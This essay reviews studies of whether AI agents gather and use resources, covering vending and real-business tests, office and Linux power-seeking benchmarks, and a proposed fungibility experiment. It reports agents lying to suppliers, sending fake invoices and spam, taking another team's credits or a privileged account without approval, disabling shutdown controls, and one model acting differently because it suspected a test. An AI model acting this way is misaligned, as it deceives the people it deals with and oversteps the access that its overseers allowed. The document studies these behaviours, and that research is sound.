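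Some of the profit came from lying. After its supplier refused to give it a discount, Opus 5.5 told a rival supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the rival matched them. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Lying evidently helps in particular deals, but it can't explain the ranking, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

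General ability doesn't explain it either. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but it came only 12th in the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had read the paper about the test and recognised the setting. It suspected that customer complaints were exam questions and that its trading partners were fake, and it placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its score may reflect suspicion more than commercial skill.

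A high score in these tests is good evidence that a model can plan, bargain and keep track of its affairs for a simulated year, and many other goals need those abilities. It is much weaker evidence that the model could use its profits for something else. Money is both the means and the goal in these tests, so GPT-6 Astra, for example, never had to use its $15,515 for another purpose, such as protecting a forest.

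A larger simulation shows that agents can fail to use resources well even when running a business. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. Every run ended with more money than it started with, but four of the five models earned less than a simple stock-control rule. The rule finished with about 211,000 yuan, GPT-6.1 Sol with 309,000 and the other models with between 92,000 and 148,000.

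The weaker models often bought goods competently and then failed to sell them. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that had not sold for weeks and ordered 80 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty about a quarter of the time, even though it had suitable products in the warehouse. These mistakes resemble the surplus keys, except that the models had been told that buying stock was not a gain in itself.

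Among the five models, those with higher compute spending did not consistently make higher profits. GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were about 80 times those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it added about 2.9 times as much to its assets. But Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost several times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and both earned less than it did.

### Real money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. By August, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, AI agents were running seven real vending machines at AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock and prices, and Andon Labs' staff could restock the machines for a fee.

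Agents that have to find their own customers have done badly. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a model that received a working phone app, $350 and 24 hours. It made useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with $250.50, five more users and no new revenue.

The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle most of the time. Together they used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent $360 on other purchases.

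In the newest test, the winner made no sales. Three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The results below come from the figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

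*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) compared three agents by their bank balances. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, putting only $65 per business into advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, particularly under rules that forbade contacting strangers, so the test is a poor measure of what the models could earn in a year. The result does show that ranking agents by bank balance can reward one that never tries to use its money.

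At least one case has gone better. Andon Labs signed a lease on a café in Stockholm, which an agent couldn't legally have done itself, and let an agent called Mona run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an enthusiastic account of the first two weeks. Unlike any of the online businesses, the café had passers-by.

Earning money is also a narrow part of most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

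### Do models take resources that nobody offered?

All these agents had instructions to make money or grow a business. The convergence thesis predicts that agents with unrelated goals will gather resources too. An early test was the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, in which Alexander Pan and colleagues had agents play text-based adventure games and scored their pursuit of power. They found some tension between winning points and behaving ethically. But adventure stories often reward ambition, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave at work.

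*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses office tasks instead. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is short. The model can reduce usage and request an extension, or it can take a shortcut by using another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut is to submit a computing job through a more privileged account that isn't the model's own. Some tasks don't involve resources, such as those where the shortcut is to disable a shutdown control. A program inspects the system afterwards and records separately whether the model finished the task and whether it took the shortcut.

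Ten models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models did so in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The circumstances mattered a great deal:

- With the shortcut forbidden and the official route open, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. With the official route blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
- Where the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs. When it was permitted but no longer helped with the task, that fell to about 0.5%.
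- Telling models that success was critical made no difference.

The second comparison is probably the best evidence here for instrumental convergence, because it changes only how useful the shortcut is. The rates are still low, perhaps partly because models completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, which left almost no room for a shortcut to help.

When the official route was blocked, an agent could achieve more by taking more resources. GLM-5.1 covered the budget shortfall by moving 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished, as an agent with a side constraint would.

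In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found similarly low rates when they gave seven models control of a Linux computer and a series of maintenance tasks. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what each task needed, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Over 2,800 tasks, the corrected rates of power-seeking ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge's average score for taking resources was under 1%, lower than its score for unauthorised changes to the system.

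Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking. It could see the names of later tasks, guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record at least partly because it gave up early on hard tasks. Its completion rate over all tasks did not exceed 43% under any of the test's conditions. Across all the models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps as in those that took five or fewer, which fits the finding about blocked routes.

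### Prompts, role-play and training

A model might take resources because its instructions hint that it should, or because it is playing a scheming machine. Prompts can produce this behaviour. When Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, the judge flagged every run. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier studies found models sabotaging their own shutdown, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

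Role-play seems a less likely explanation for the shortcuts in the office tasks. Reviewers found that a model clearly suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and ten of those contained no shortcut. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, though. Wording still affected how often models took shortcuts. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4.

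Training also changes the rate. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at several stages of its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts from 2025 that invite reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. If rewarding a model for reaching goals teaches it to seek power, reinforcement learning should raise the share of answers with such reasoning. That share was 25% before reinforcement learning and preference training, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. The prompts' wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores.

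This counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. However, the result comes from only one small model, and two AI judges agreed on just 55% of its answers at the peak. The benchmark also scores what a model writes about actions such as copying itself, not whether it actually acquires any computers.

A deeper problem is that studies define power-seeking differently. Azarm and colleagues count gathering resources as power-seeking only if the agent gathers more than the task needs. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, counts any action aimed mainly at control, influence or resources beyond those needed for short-term survival. An agent that honestly saved for a task next year would be power-seeking under the second definition but not the first. Low rates in the office and Linux tests therefore offer some reassurance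 about theft and hoarding, but they don't show how much these agents could achieve with resources they were free to use.

### A direct test of fungibility

None of these experiments gives the same agent different amounts of money, compute and influence and then measures its progress on several dissimilar goals. Shi and colleagues compare computing costs with earnings, but they do so across different models and for only one goal.

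A direct test could start with a list of goals that have different bottlenecks:

- computing digits of pi
- getting permission to use a photograph whose owner rarely sells
- obtaining a translation that native speakers judge to be good
- beating a rival agent in a ranking
- finishing a fixed piece of work with as little energy as possible

Each agent would receive one goal and a budget of $10, $100 or $1,000, both assigned at random. Good earners are probably also good planners, so if agents kept their own earnings instead, the richer ones might succeed through better planning, and researchers would wrongly attribute their success to money.

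Comparing the same model's progress at the three budgets would show the rate at which money converts into progress on each goal. If ten times the money brought nearly ten times as many digits of pi but no more permissions from the photographer, money would help with some goals, but the claim that it helps all goals about equally would be false. Comparing different models at the same budget would show whether those that do well on Vending-Bench 2 also spend money effectively on these goals, though with only ten or so models the result would be rough.

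A further comparison would test fungibility, or how easily agents can trade one means for another. Some agents would receive their budget as money, some as compute of the same market value, and some as influence, perhaps introductions to people who could help. Half of each group would be allowed to trade. Suppose pi agents that start with compute reach 100 million digits, while those that start with money reach 5 million without trading and 90 million with it. Trading would then recover 85 million of the 95 million digits lost by starting with money instead of compute, or about 89%. For the photograph, trading might recover almost nothing.

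Three budgets, three forms, two trading rules and five goals make 90 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take 1,800 runs, slightly more than Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues carried out. The budgets would cost at most $666,000, plus the fees for running the models. Influence would be the hardest resource to provide, because researchers can't give an agent other people's goodwill, and an introduction may be useless once the helper learns what the agent wants.

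This design tests whether resources are valuable. Gallow distinguishes this from whether they are worth pursuing, which needs a separate test. In a second version, agents would start with few resources and divide a week between earning more and working on their goal. Researchers would assign some agents a fixed split, to check whether those that chose to spend more time earning had chosen well.

The purchases should be real wherever possible. In a simulation, the programmer has to decide whether the photographer will sell and at what price, so the conversion rate would partly reflect those assumptions, as it does in the formal models. Real sellers would also give a model like Claude Fable 5.2 less reason to suspect that everyone it deals with is fake.
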